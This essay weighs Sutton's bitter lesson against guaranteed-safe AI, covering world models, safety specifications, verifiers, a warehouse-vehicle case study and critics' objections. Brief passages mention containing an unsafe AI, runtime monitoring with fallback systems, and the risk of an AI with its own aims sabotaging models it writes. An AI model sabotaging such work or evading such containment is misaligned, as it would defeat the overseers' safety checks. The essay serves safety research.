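# The bitter lesson and guaranteed-safe AI: hand-built versus human-checked models and specifications

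## The bitter lesson and guaranteed-safe AI

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of AI research, general methods that use growing computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. Rich Sutton named the claim and gave its best-known statement in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that a robot hits someone. The guarantee depends on a mathematical description of the robot's surroundings and a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The researchers behind these approaches want people to be able to examine both.

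In AI's past, descriptions that people could read were usually written by people. Guaranteed-safe AI can therefore look like another attempt to build in human knowledge, and Sutton argues that such attempts lose in the long run.

### Sutton's argument and his cases

The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a trend best known in the form of Moore's law, and Sutton assumes it will continue. He thinks most AI researchers have nonetheless worked as if the computation available to a system were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve the system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake methods that can't. He names two kinds of technique that seem to scale without limit as computation grows: search, which tries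 out a very large number of possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience.

Sutton grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice they do. Time that researchers spend on one is time they don't spend on the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Encoded knowledge also complicates a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation. Much of the argument depends on this last point, because otherwise researchers could start with encoded knowledge and add computation later. On his account, encoded knowledge helps at first but later limits progress, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach.

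His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later through search and self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns to estimate how good a position is. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, beating systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed local features. Modern neural networks perform much better and keep little of this beyond convolution (applying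 the same small filter to every part of the image) and a few assumptions about which changes to an image don't matter.

The chess case is less clear-cut than it seems. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, read what the builders of Deep Blue, the 1997 program, wrote about it. At its peak, Deep Blue evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second on special chips. It judged those positions with about 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook blocked by a pawn about half its open-file value if the pawn was in a position to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the program a hybrid. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero had no hand-engineered features and taught itself chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that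 Deep Blue would have crushed a 1997 version of AlphaZero, though he says he has no evidence for this.

Nielsen's wider complaint is that "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis could mean five years or a hundred, which is little help to a researcher who must choose a method today. He adds that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human insight into algorithms has contributed far more to integer factorization than Moore's law has. He quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

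These objections limit where the lesson applies and make its timing less certain. They do less to weaken its claim that general methods eventually win in the domains Sutton picked, since AlphaZero did eventually arrive and didn't need the 8,000 features. The long run also matters for guaranteed-safe AI, because its advocates have future, more powerful systems in mind. Rezende's qualification matters more here. A safety guarantee must describe some things that are easy to express mathematically, such as a vehicle's braking distance, and others that are not, such as human behaviour.

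### Two claims that are easy to run together

The performance claim is that general learning and search outperform encoded human knowledge. It is separate from the readability claim, which is that the products of massive computation can still be explicit and open to inspection.

Sutton's histories support the performance claim. They compare how well systems played games, transcribed speech or recognised images, but not how much people could understand of the winning systems. His remarks on the complexity of minds come closer to the question of readability. But when he sums up what he wants, he says the search for good approximations should be "by our methods, not by us". This specifies who does the searching, not whether the result is a table of numbers or a page of code.

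The performance claim neither implies nor excludes the readability claim. In AlphaZero, learning outperformed hand-built chess knowledge, but it produced a neural network, a large collection of numerical weights that nobody can read as a theory of chess. Search and learning can also produce programs. A language model is itself an unreadable product of massive learning, but it can write ordinary source code, which an engineer can inspect whether the code is good or bad. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme in this field, Nora Ammann cites a case in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

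Logical independence doesn't make readability free. Let $X$ be the set of all artifacts that could do some job, where an artifact is any product that someone can examine apart from its maker: a program, a proof, a model, a set of network weights. Let $E \subseteq X$ be the readable ones, and let $J(x)$ measure how well artifact $x$ does the job. Then

$$\max_{x \in E} J(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} J(x).$$

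The best readable artifact can at most equal the best artifact of any kind. How large the gap is depends on the domain. For sorting a list it is zero, because people already have short programs that sort as well as anything could. For predicting what people will do, it may be large: Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the position paper that defines the field, themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. (The inequality also concerns the best artifact that exists. A finite search might do better among short programs than among weights, if the data are few and the right answer happens to be a short program.)

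For any domain, we need to find out whether AI can produce readable artifacts at all, and how much worse they perform than unreadable ones. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) takes an optimistic position, proposing agents that refine a predictive model from experience while they build a symbolic abstraction of it that formal reasoning can operate on. This is a research vision, and the results behind it are for separate pieces of such a system.

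### Who made it, and who can read it

The maker of an artifact and its readability vary separately, and every combination exists.

| | People can read it | People cannot readily read it |
|---|---|---|
| **People made it** | Deep Blue's rule for valuing a rook behind a pawn | Old software whose purpose engineers must infer from the code |
| **AI made it** | A short program in which a language model describes how traffic behaves | AlphaZero's network weights |

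Human authorship doesn't guarantee understanding, though people tend to assume it does. Dalrymple and colleagues list replacing legacy code among their applications, and one step is to have AI infer what the code was for. That purpose has been lost even though programmers wrote every line in a language with a defined meaning.

Readability also has degrees that a table doesn't show. An engineer can read any line of a 16,000-line toolkit in seconds but may need weeks to understand the whole toolkit.

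Sutton's evidence mostly compares the top left cell, readable models made by people, with the bottom right, unreadable models made by learning algorithms. When neural networks replaced hand-designed features in vision, the maker and the readability changed at once, so we can't separate their effects. The old systems may have lost because people had written them, or because anything simple enough for people to read was too simple for the task. Readable models made by AI would avoid the first problem but not the second. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI are betting on these models, which belong in the bottom left cell, and Sutton's four cases contain almost no evidence about them.

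### Explicit, human-checked, machine-checked

Three terms are more precise than "readable" here. An artifact is explicit if its content is written in a language with a defined meaning, such as code or logic, rather than in network weights. It is human-checked if people who understand it have read and approved it. It is machine-checked if a small trusted program has confirmed it, whether or not anyone understands it.

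In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A checking program compares each step with the rules and contains nothing about what the theorem means. A proof a million lines long can therefore be explicit and machine-checked even if nobody has understood it. Dalrymple and colleagues put the checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. *AI and World Models* (2026) also notes that ordinary, reliable software with no AI in it can verify a symbolic proof, which is much easier than finding one.

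Like proofs, certificates are much easier to check than to find. A certificate is a mathematical object whose validity implies some property. Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example. A pendulum with friction has zero energy when it hangs at rest and positive energy in every nearby state, and its energy never rises as it moves. Those facts are enough to show, without solving the equations of motion, that a pendulum that starts near rest stays near rest. A Lyapunov function is any quantity that plays the role energy plays here. Engineers may be unable to write one down for a power grid controlled by a neural network, but it may be feasible to train a second network to serve as the function and have a checker confirm that it meets the conditions, in which case the certificate would be machine-checked without being explicit.

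A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that it is the conclusion people wanted or that the premises describe the actual warehouse, hospital or power grid. Ammann concludes that, for her programme, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI agents take over the search for proofs, so those are what people must understand and audit.

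### What a guaranteed-safe system consists of

Dalrymple and colleagues, seventeen researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, contrast their proposal with the current practice of testing AI systems before release. Testing can find failures, but passing every test doesn't show that none exist. Under their Definition 3.1, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

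The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. Under the definition, the specification should express society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's output must be quantitative: a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate with a guarantee of convergence. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

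For example, a warehouse robot's policy $\pi$ is whatever turns its past observations and actions into its next motor command. The world model $m$ takes a state of the warehouse (the positions of robot, shelves and people) and a command, and returns the probabilities of the possible next states. In the paper's formal version it returns a set of probability distributions, because the modeller sometimes has no basis for choosing a single one, which economists and statisticians call Knightian uncertainty. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ with values between 0 and 1. Here it could be the probability that the robot enters a square of floor where a person stands during one shift, and the permitted maximum might be one in a million. The verifier computes or bounds $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the robot qualifies if the result lies in the permitted range.

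Guaranteed-safe AI does not require the policy to be readable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach is agnostic about how developers produced the core AI system, and that the guarantee holds even if the system remains uninterpretable. The robot's controller can be a giant neural network trained with as much computation as is available. The world model and the specification, however, must be explicit. Chess is similar in that people wrote down the rules, which are an exact world model of the game, and AlphaZero started learning from there.

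*Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a small case study of a vehicle patrolling a warehouse. It describes the vehicle's situation with four yes-or-no questions: is it passing through a door, is there a static obstacle, is a person present, and is another vehicle present? The answers yield sixteen possible situations. The probabilities of moving from each situation to any other, or to a failure state that the vehicle cannot leave, come from test data. When all four answers are no, the vehicle stays in that situation with probability 0.85 at each step, a person appears with probability 0.03, and the vehicle fails directly with probability 0.01. Once a person is present, the probability of failure at each step is 0.07.

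To get from single steps to a longer period, the software applies one rule repeatedly. Let $f_k(s)$ be the probability of failure within $k$ steps from situation $s$, and $P(s,s')$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. Then

$$f_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, f_{k-1}(s'),$$

with $f$ equal to 1 at the failure state for every $k$, and $f_0$ equal to 0 everywhere else. This is a simple instance of probabilistic model checking, a technique that engineers also use to construct robot policies directly from a formal specification, as the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports. For failure in fewer than ten steps, Proma and colleagues obtained 0.20 from the empty situation, 0.37 with a person present, and 0.44 with another vehicle present, the worst result of all. No warehouse would accept such figures, and the case study serves only to illustrate the method. But they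 show what a specification does. Under a limit of 0.25, the vehicle would pass if it starts in an empty space and fail if it starts near a person, and its engineers would know which situation to work on.

The example falls short of Definition 3.1 in three ways. All failures share one state, so a collision with a shelf counts the same as a collision with a person, although Proma and colleagues note that separate failure states are easy to add. The model includes no actions, and its transition probabilities describe this vehicle with its present controller, so a new controller would need new tests. The study also assumes that testers never observed four of the sixteen situations, those in which the vehicle passes through a door with a static obstacle present, and the final model leaves them out. A safety guarantee should cover rare and awkward events like an obstructed doorway, but every figure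 above holds only if the vehicle never encounters one.

### What the guarantee requires of the model

A guarantee proved in a model is only as reliable as the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification over $n$ steps in the model will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37 per cent over a thousand steps.

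One remedy is to require the model to be sound but not exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, distinguishes the two. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if it does, even though the model gives no exact value. In the warehouse, a sound model might limit walking speed but allow a person to turn in any direction at any moment. This model is nearly useless for predicting where people will walk, but a robot that is safe under it is safe around anyone who keeps to the speed limit.

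This weakens the analogy with Sutton's cases, where the winning system was the one with the best predictions or the best play. A safety model can do its job even if its predictions are much worse than another model's. But the more possibilities it allows, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. A robot that must allow for every conceivable movement of every person may never get approval to leave its charging station. A useful model therefore has to exclude many things that won't happen, and excluding them correctly takes knowledge of the world.

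The dispute is over where that knowledge comes from. In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic understood the plan as requiring people to "manually" build an interpretable world model about as smart as the AI it constrains, and thought this very likely unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour. The reply was that nobody has to build the model by hand, since people and language models could write it together, and that it need only predict the variables that matter to the specification. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's own plan, likewise assigns the modelling to language models of nearly human-level generality.

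Funding has since moved in the same direction. ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, had planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped this plan because general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to the tools. The decision fits Sutton's argument, but it leaves people to audit what the general models write. If AI makes the world models and specifications, does guaranteed-safe AI honour the bitter lesson, or does requiring that people can check them bring back the handicap of hand-built models?

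## The case that the lesson counts against explicit models and specifications

The strongest form of the objection is that if the world is too complex to describe in a form people can read, an explicit world model will hold a system back whether a person or a language model wrote it. The four arguments for this conclusion concern the complexity of the world, the constraints that readability puts on learning, the limited capacity of human checkers, and the gap between any model and the world.

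Sutton supplied much of the material for the objection, but he wrote in 2001 and 2019, before anyone had defined guaranteed-safe AI. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* names the bitter lesson and infers from it that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. But the essay is about understanding AI in general, and it proposes a "science of artificial minds" as the remedy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), do discuss guaranteed-safe AI directly, but they argue from the complexity of the world and don't mention the bitter lesson.

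### Endless complexity

Sutton draws two general points from his history of AI. The first is that methods that scale with computation are powerful. The second is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He argues that these belong to the outside world and are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. He wants agents that can discover as people do rather than ones that contain what people have discovered.

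A warehouse robot's world model consists of positions in space, shelves, and people with their own goals, which are the kinds of things on Sutton's list. Readers can easily take the passage as a rejection of explicit models altogether.

The text supports a narrower reading. Sutton objects to building human findings into an agent in place of a method that could find them. He still expects the meta-methods to arrive at "good approximations", which leave things out. He specifies only that methods, not people, should search for them, so a method that searched through millions of programs and returned a short one would comply. His closing reason, that building in our discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works, is also specific to research on learning. That difficulty matters a great deal for understanding discovery, but much less for determining whether a robot will hit a person.

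But "irredeemably" is still a prediction, even on the narrower reading. If nobody can simplify the contents of minds, no amount of computation will find short and accurate models of them, because none exist. So Sutton forbids results found by hand, but only predicts that explicit results will be poor. His evidence for that prediction comes from cases in which people did the searching.

The best short reply is that a complex domain can have simple parts, and a safety guarantee may need only those parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that proves theorems from them well. In their view, whether an interpretable world model is easier to create than an interpretable policy is an empirical question for each domain. Their two examples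 favour their argument because people chose the rules of chess and the axioms of geometry, unlike the rules by which pedestrians move.

In the online discussion of their paper, the critic who doubted that anyone could build the world model also argued that predicting only the variables that matter for safety would not help, because those variables can depend on anything else in the world. He compared this to predicting only the lower-case version of a text, which is no easier than predicting the text itself. The reply was that cryptographers can already prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without a predictive model of its users, and engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate.

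Each side is right about some specifications. "The AI never sends data outside this channel" is like the bridge example, while "The AI never gives harmful advice" is closer to the lower-case text example. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens to them afterwards.

### Readability as built-in knowledge

Even if a learning algorithm finds the world model, people still choose the language it must write in, often the variables it may use, and the maximum length they are willing to audit. Each choice rules out some models before learning starts. Requiring a readable model therefore builds in human knowledge, and we should expect this to help at first and limit progress later, as Sutton says such knowledge does.

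Data can't supply a variable that a model's designers left out. In the warehouse case study by Proma and colleagues, four yes-or-no questions define sixteen situations. From each situation, the vehicle can move to any of the sixteen or to failure. These seventeen probabilities must sum to one, so each situation has sixteen free numbers, and the model has 256 in all. More test data will make these numbers more accurate, but it won't add separate probabilities for a wet floor, because none of the four questions is about the floor.

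A limit on length has a similar effect. Let $J(x)$ again measure how well a model $x$ does its job, and let $E_k$ be the set of explicit models at most $k$ bits long. This set has at most $2^{k+1}-1$ members, so the best score in it,

$$J_k^* = \max_{x \in E_k} J(x),$$

is a fixed number. More computation can bring a search closer to $J_k^*$ but never past it. If people can audit only so many pages, $k$ stays where it is while the computation available to unrestricted learners continues to grow. However, the formula doesn't tell us how low the ceiling is. A single page of code is about 20,000 bits, which allows far more programs than any search could try, and Newton's laws of motion need less than a page.

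One commenter, in an online exchange about a different research group's mathematical work, invoked the bitter lesson by name and gave an example of such a ceiling. A naive Bayes spam filter combines evidence from individual words, and anyone who studies it long enough can see how much each word counts. It worked well enough to revolutionise spam filtering. But models for speech transcription and object recognition use bigger tables of numbers, and people soon lose track of what the numbers mean. The commenter regards the mistake that the bitter lesson warns against as a special case of wrongly assuming that people can make the workings of intelligence mostly legible.

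Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the argument when they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, tested by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have already proposed. Level 3 is a causal model, or a distribution over such models, that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics. If the bitter lesson applies here, a ranking of the same options by how well they would predict a crowd or an economy would probably be close to the reverse.

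To reduce the risk from insufficient training, they suggest encouraging a learning system to produce theories that it can translate into natural language and back with minimal error. This would also filter out any accurate theory that relies on concepts for which people have no words.

Language models may not avoid the problem. The programs they write are readable partly because they trained on programs that people wrote. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton as saying on a podcast in September 2025 that large language models clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. A world model that a language model writes could inherit people's usual variables and simplifications even though no person wrote any of it.

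Defenders can reply that every learning system starts with some constraints, and that a constraint should be judged by how much it reduces performance. Sutton himself counts modern vision networks among the lesson's successes, although they have convolution built in.

The constraint of readability can also be applied after learning, which leaves the network free to learn in whatever way works. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm from the trained network as Python code. Tegmark and his colleagues then translated the code into Dafny, a language for formal verification, and proved that it adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training set.

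Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact algorithm, so the translation into code lost nothing. There may be no short program to extract from a network that predicts how people behave.

### Human checking does not grow with computation

Long before *The Bitter Lesson*, in an essay of 12 November 2001, Sutton (2001) complained that AI researchers had failed to turn over responsibility for AI systems to the systems themselves. He argued that a system that relies too much on manual tuning cannot grow past what a few programmers can hold in their heads, and he asked whether people or the machine should keep a system's knowledge correct. Three days later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) answered with the Verification Principle, which holds that an AI system can build up and keep correct only the knowledge it can check without human help.

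He uses "verification" to mean a test against experience, not a proof. Sutton (2001) gives the example of a robot that detects chairs by sight and relies on people to tell it which detections were right. If it could try to sit down, it could measure its own success and correct the detector itself. He admits that this kind of verification is much harder than entering facts. "There is a book on the table" takes a moment to write, but verifying even a small part of it involves the sights and sensations of picking up the book.

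The principle counts against human checkers as well as human builders. Sutton argues that knowledge systems will stay brittle and no larger than "what people can monitor and understand themselves" as long as people must step in to detect errors and unforeseen interactions. Monitoring is a form of checking, whoever built the system. His main target is CYC, Doug Lenat's attempt to codify vast amounts of everyday knowledge in a database. Sutton notes that such projects use special representations to make it easier for people to understand the knowledge and keep it right, and he calls the approach the antithesis of what he wants. The 2001 essays therefore count more strongly against guaranteed-safe AI than the 2019 essay, where he objects to people doing the discovering.

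His remarks on early chess programs suggest why checking gets harder so quickly. Programmers wrote rules for what kinds of moves to make in what kinds of positions, and the more rules they added, the more the rules interacted in unexpected ways. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a rulebook ten times as long has about a hundred times as many possible conflicts, even counting only those between two rules. More computation can easily produce the longer rulebook, but it doesn't increase the number of experts available to check it.

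A further difficulty with world models, which proofs don't have, is that many of their statements take far longer to verify than to propose. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can suggest it in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Many scientific hypotheses are like this. Similarly, an expert who reads in a world model that pedestrians never step backwards into a robot's path will understand the claim but may not know whether it is true.

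Part of the reply comes from Sutton's own example of Deep Blue. He counts its search as successful verification because the search tree shows that a move leads to a good position. But the program took the rules of chess as given, along with a scoring function that people had tuned. Similarly, a guaranteed-safe verifier benefits from more computation but takes the world model and the specification as given. The Verification Principle therefore favours automating the verifier, as guaranteed-safe AI does, but the model and the specification remain open to Sutton's objection. He complains that planning systems assume people will accurately enter the outcome of every action by hand, when many outcomes are uncertain, such as whether Leslie will be there if he takes a bagel to her office.

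Defenders can also argue that people need not repeat the work for each new AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once satisfactory specifications and scalable verification methods exist, checking another system against them will take much less work. Ammann would reduce the human task further, to the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to monitor the AI while it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup system if observations suggest that the world model is inaccurate. For example, a robot might detect someone running faster than its model allows. Such an observation tests the model against experience, which is roughly what Sutton asked for.

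Self-verification also has limits. A robot can find out whether a chair will hold it by sitting down, but that won't tell it whether it ought to sit there, which depends on what people will accept. And if we doubt an AI system's reliability or aims, its own report that it has verified its knowledge gives us little independent reason to trust it. Sutton was trying to make AI systems capable of maintaining large amounts of knowledge, not to give outsiders a guarantee.

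### Whether the model fits the world

Hatfield-Dodds knows formal methods well. He has maintained Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs by searching through randomly generated inputs, and he estimates that something like a million developers use it. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several safety methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He objects that Dalrymple and colleagues' framework only moves the problem, because someone who proves an AI system safe relative to a world model must then convince everyone else that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather see the time spent directly on threat modelling, which means listing concerns and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

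He comes closest to Sutton when he discusses competition. He doubts that developers can write explicit software that beats machine learning where machine learning is strongest. He is happy to use such software wherever it performs better, but he expects developers to use machine learning for the remaining tasks, and someone has to deal with the risks of that. This objection applies mainly to proposals to replace neural networks with verified software. Guaranteed-safe AI does not require that replacement for the controller, but its explicit world model may still predict less well than a learned simulator would.

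Dickson illustrates the gap between model and world with figures from Mars missions. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to guarantee that certain internal flaws would not cause a failure in the software that helped land the Perseverance rover in 2021. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software and programming errors account for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of it.

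Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, we would have to simulate the virus and the body together over years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one especially simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would require about 1.4 million petabytes. Even with a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine, the buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine, including its wires and transistors, matches the one the proof describes.

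Dickson also grants that AI will help with proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will help enough with models and specifications. Human experts have already put millions of hours into these problems, and he doubts that adding many more workers at their level would make enough difference. He thinks AI would help enough only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. This forecast, made in August 2024, depends more on the pace of AI progress than his other arguments do. ARIA was much more optimistic about that pace when it decided the following year to rely on general-purpose models.

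Like Hatfield-Dodds, he doesn't want to abandon formal methods. He would keep using them to find flaws in the code that runs power plants and water treatment works, and to check the approximate models inside cars and drones. He would look for other ways to address the most serious AI threats.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made, since they mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine that refuses every sequence on a list needs no simulation of a human body. This is a fair point about the synthesisers, but the same paper also describes an AI agent that could verify, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound. Dickson's objection applies in full to that second proposal, because a list can't be used to assess the risk of a new virus.

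The British programme's current plans are closer to the modest version. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an account of a podcast conversation with Dalrymple, the plan is to contain an unsafe AI and verify the software and small neural networks it produces before anyone deploys them. Usable tools should arrive by the end of 2027.

A related worry is that a capable world model would be impractical to inspect. One researcher, who was discussing brain-like AI online and didn't appeal to the bitter lesson, imagined a model with ten million unlabelled concepts and a billion connections between them. One connection might record that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but an inspector would see only two code numbers and a strength. He estimated that a person at work consults and revises such a model about five times a second. At that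 rate the model changes 432,000 times a day. An inspector who needed one minute per change would take 300 days to review a single day's learning, and by then a competitor who skipped the inspection would be far ahead.

This is a serious problem for any plan to read the world model out of a capable AI. Guaranteed-safe AI can avoid it by using a separate explicit model, but that model must still be good enough to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. The critic who compared the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* to predicting lower-case text also raised the case of software that exploits an undiscovered flaw. If the model can't distinguish such software from harmless code, a cautious verifier will have to reject all code. He thought that telling them apart would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

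Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

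The point about assumptions is a good response to Hatfield-Dodds. A list of threats, with reasons why each is or isn't a problem, is an informal world model and can be wrong in the same ways as a formal one. His disagreement is then about whether writing the model in formal language is worth the effort, and the answer will differ between a login system and a chatbot. The inference from dangerous AI to accurate models is less convincing. A dangerous AI would show that an accurate model exists, but it might exist only as network weights, and the critics claim that nobody can write it in a form people can read.

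## The reply that AI builds the models and people check them

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI answer that AI can write the world models and specifications, and people can check them instead of writing them by hand. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, applied this answer to the bitter lesson in a reply to critics. She reads the lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics, though people often take it to mean that symbolic approaches in general are doomed. On her reading, it favours anything that scales well with parallel computation, such as learning and search, and she wants to use both to produce formal models.

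Her reading fits Sutton's text, but it leaves open how a method would find an explicit world model and how much work people would still have to do to check it.

### Where hand-building ends and checking begins

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5, although the lowest and highest levels have no model. At Level 0, assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Levels 1 to 4 range from black-box simulators to models proved sound against physics. Level 5 has no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. An example is a proof that a program sorts any list it receives. Such proofs can only cover a system's inputs and outputs, so they can't establish that a robot never hits anyone.

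At Level 3, people don't have to build the model by hand, because machine learning may generate it for human experts to audit. People have less to do at Level 2, where they don't have to read everything that a learned generator produces. At Level 4, a proof that the model is sound replaces the experts' judgement.

The paper places hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with its definitions. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have written epidemic simulators. But nobody has proved that an epidemic simulator is a sound abstraction of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues value hand-built models because their makers understand the assumptions and know where they apply. They doubt that people could write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand.

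They rank specifications in the same way, on eight levels:

| Level | Specification | Who writes it and who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | None in writing | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Natural-language text | A black-box AI system interprets it |
| 3 | Formal statements of a few properties that are fairly easy to express | People write it |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that connect some human concepts to physical states | People can read the logic but not the networks |
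| 5 | Formal statements composed of smaller parts | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them |
| 6 | Formal statements of comprehensive safety properties | People write it, with substantial effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in any context | Not specified |

At Level 5 for specifications, as at Level 3 for world models, AI does the writing and people check it. Hand-written specifications rank both below and above this, at Levels 3 and 6. The levels are ranked on the assumption that each approach succeeds, whereas the bitter lesson is about which approaches succeed. A follower of Sutton could therefore accept the whole table and still expect nobody to reach Level 6.

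An auditor who checks every part at Level 5 can also miss conflicts between the parts. They might approve both "the robot stops when a person is near" and "the robot never stands in front of a fire exit". These rules conflict if someone approaches the robot while it is passing a fire exit.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

Dalrymple and colleagues propose two main ways for AI to produce a world model. In one, a language model writes probabilistic programs, which are ordinary code that also makes random choices, so each run produces one possible course of events.

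For the warehouse robot, a language model might write a program that draws a worker's speed from a range, picks a direction, and gives the worker a small chance of turning around. Running this program 10,000 times gives a distribution of outcomes. If the worker ends up in the robot's path in 40 of the runs, the estimated risk is 0.4 per cent. If a sensor then reports that the worker is running, the software keeps only the runs that agree with the report, say 500 of them. If the worker ends up in the robot's path in 20 of those, the estimated risk rises to 4 per cent. Engineers can compare such predictions with recorded data, have the language model revise the program where it fails, and give the result to a domain expert to read.

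The expert should be able to follow the program, because language models learned to program from code that people wrote. The program counts as a Level 2, Level 3 or possibly Level 4 model depending on how thoroughly people audit it, so more auditing can raise its level even if the code stays the same.

With more computation, a larger language model may write better programs, a longer search can test more of them against the data, and more runs of each program give more precise estimates. But none of this guarantees that the programs model the world more accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges, and tests of code world models, which language models write as programs, now provide some evidence on this.

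Ammann doesn't want AI to do all the writing. Full automation would expose people to the AI's mistakes, and to deliberate sabotage if the AI had aims of its own. She would train narrow AI systems to be expert in a modelling language and to help human experts by suggesting parts of a model, proposing edits, and generating counterexamples that reveal gaps. This is safer, but it gives up some of the advantage she claims for learning and search. If experts help write every model, their time limits the number and size of the models.

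### Bayesian inference over theories

The other method learns a world model from data while keeping track of many possible theories. Neural networks often make confident predictions in unfamiliar situations and are wrong. Bayesian inference addresses this, at least in principle, by giving each theory $T$ a probability in light of the data $D$:

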